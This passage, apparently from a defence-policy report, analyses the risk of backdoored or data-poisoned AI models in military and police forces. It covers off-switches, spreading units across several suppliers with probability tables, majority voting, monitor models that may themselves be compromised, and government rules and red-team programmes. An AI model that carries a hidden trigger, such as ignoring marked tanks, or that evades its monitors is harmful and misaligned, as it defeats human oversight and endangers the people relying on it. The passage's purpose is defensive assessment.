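These limits make a payload less likely to be useful, but only when the payload is an action. If a service wanted the planning agents to send out false orders, and outside limits cut the chance of a useful payload from 80% to 10%, its overall chance of success would fall from 2.8% to about 0.4%. The limits would change nothing in the original case, where the agents just stop working, and no software rule can make a vision model detect a tank it has been trained to ignore.

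Off-switches have the same gap. Forethought proposes a hard-coded switch, independent of the model, that would let people shut down autonomous weapons remotely. This would help if the weapons attacked their own side, but not if they were holding fire. An enemy who gained control of the switch could also disable the force without any backdoor. For failures of this kind, a force needs another way to do the job, such as a second sensor, a human observer or staff who can still plan with maps.

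### One, two or three models

If units use different models, one backdoor can't affect all of them. Forethought recommends buying military AI from several providers for this reason. How much this helps depends on how independent the models are.

Suppose each model has a 10% chance of containing a working backdoor that belongs to the same attacker, and the force divides its units equally among the models. For independent models, the chance that all of them have it is

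two models: 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%

three models: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%

Now suppose the suppliers all start from the same base model. It has a 5% chance of containing a backdoor, which passes to every model tuned from it. Each supplier's own work adds a separate chance of about 5.3%, so that the total for any one model is still 10%. For two models, the chance that both have a backdoor is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 × 0.053 = 5.3%

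| Models in the force | All have a backdoor, independent | At least one has, independent | All have a backdoor, shared base | At least one has, shared base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Two | 1% | 19% | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| Three | 0.1% | 27.1% | 5.0% | 19.2% |

Using three independent models instead of one makes a whole-force compromise a hundred times less likely. If the three models share a base, the risk only halves, and adding a fourth or fifth would barely lower it further, because the shared base alone leaves a 5% chance of compromise.

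With three independent models instead of one, the chance that at least a third of the force has a backdoor rises from 10% to 27%. The average share of the force affected stays at 10% in every row. Dividing the units among several models therefore makes sense for a force that can fight on after losing a third of its units but not after losing all of them. It leaves the force worse off if every unit is essential, or if the attacker needs only one way in.

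The force could instead run all three models on every unit and follow the majority. One backdoored model would then do no harm, but two would control the result everywhere. With independent models the chance of that is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

With a shared base it is about 5.8%. Voting protects each unit better than dividing the models among the units, because a single backdoored model is outvoted. But voting makes total failure more likely; the comparable figure for three independent models was 0.1%. Voting also needs three times the computing power, which a small drone may not have.

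These sums assume that two backdoored models respond to the same trigger or that the attacker can deliver both triggers at once. If that is difficult, variety helps more than the table suggests. But models bought from different companies may not be independent. Three developers may copy the same poisoned web pages, so one campaign could reach all three models. Two contractors may use the same labelled images. Forethought adds that if every weapons maker designs its software with AI from one project, that project could tamper with all of their products.

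An assessor can look for such links in the map of shared layers. Two vision models from different suppliers belong in the "shared base" columns if they derive from the same public model. Two models with different architectures, training data and labelling contractors are closer to the independent columns, though they will still share some risk. The force should also ask whether both suppliers use the same release server.

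Comparing the outputs of different models can help if the force acts on disagreements. For example, if one model reports an empty road and another reports six tanks, a person has to look at the image. A model that monitors other models can also be compromised, so *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* advises governments to get their evaluation tools from a different source than the systems they evaluate.

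### What governments require

The current version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, dates from January 2023. It requires realistic testing, including against opponents who take countermeasures, and further testing after significant changes to a system. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. These tests and reviews are good opportunities to check a model's history. But testers are unlikely to include the trigger in their tests, and the directive doesn't cover systems that aren't weapons, such as a planning assistant.

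The US defence act for the 2026 fiscal year, which became law in December 2025, addresses the problem more directly. It told the Pentagon to develop security requirements for the AI it buys, covering risks such as data poisoning and tampering. Its effect will depend on whether suppliers must provide evidence, such as signed weights and data records, or only declare that they follow good practice.

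The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include many used by police, to have protections against poisoned data and poisoned models where appropriate. It exempts systems used only for military purposes. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the start of the high-risk rules, so a police force needs to check which duties already apply to its suppliers.

SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, could supply some of the missing numbers. It began in 2025 and aims to build a team that attacks AI-enabled battlefield systems, including autonomous ground and air vehicles, under realistic conditions. The methods it covers include data poisoning.

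Such a team could plant a harmless backdoor in a copy of a force's own model and send it through the normal training, testing and release process. It could then see whether anyone noticed, and how often a marked vehicle fooled the drones at different distances. That would replace some of the guesses in the insider column with measurements. Banerjee and Aarne recommend a related exercise for developers, in which security companies try to poison leading models with government backing. That exercise could most help refine the estimate of the web attacker's chance of access, now 5%, which affects the estimate for an outsider working alone more than any other figure.
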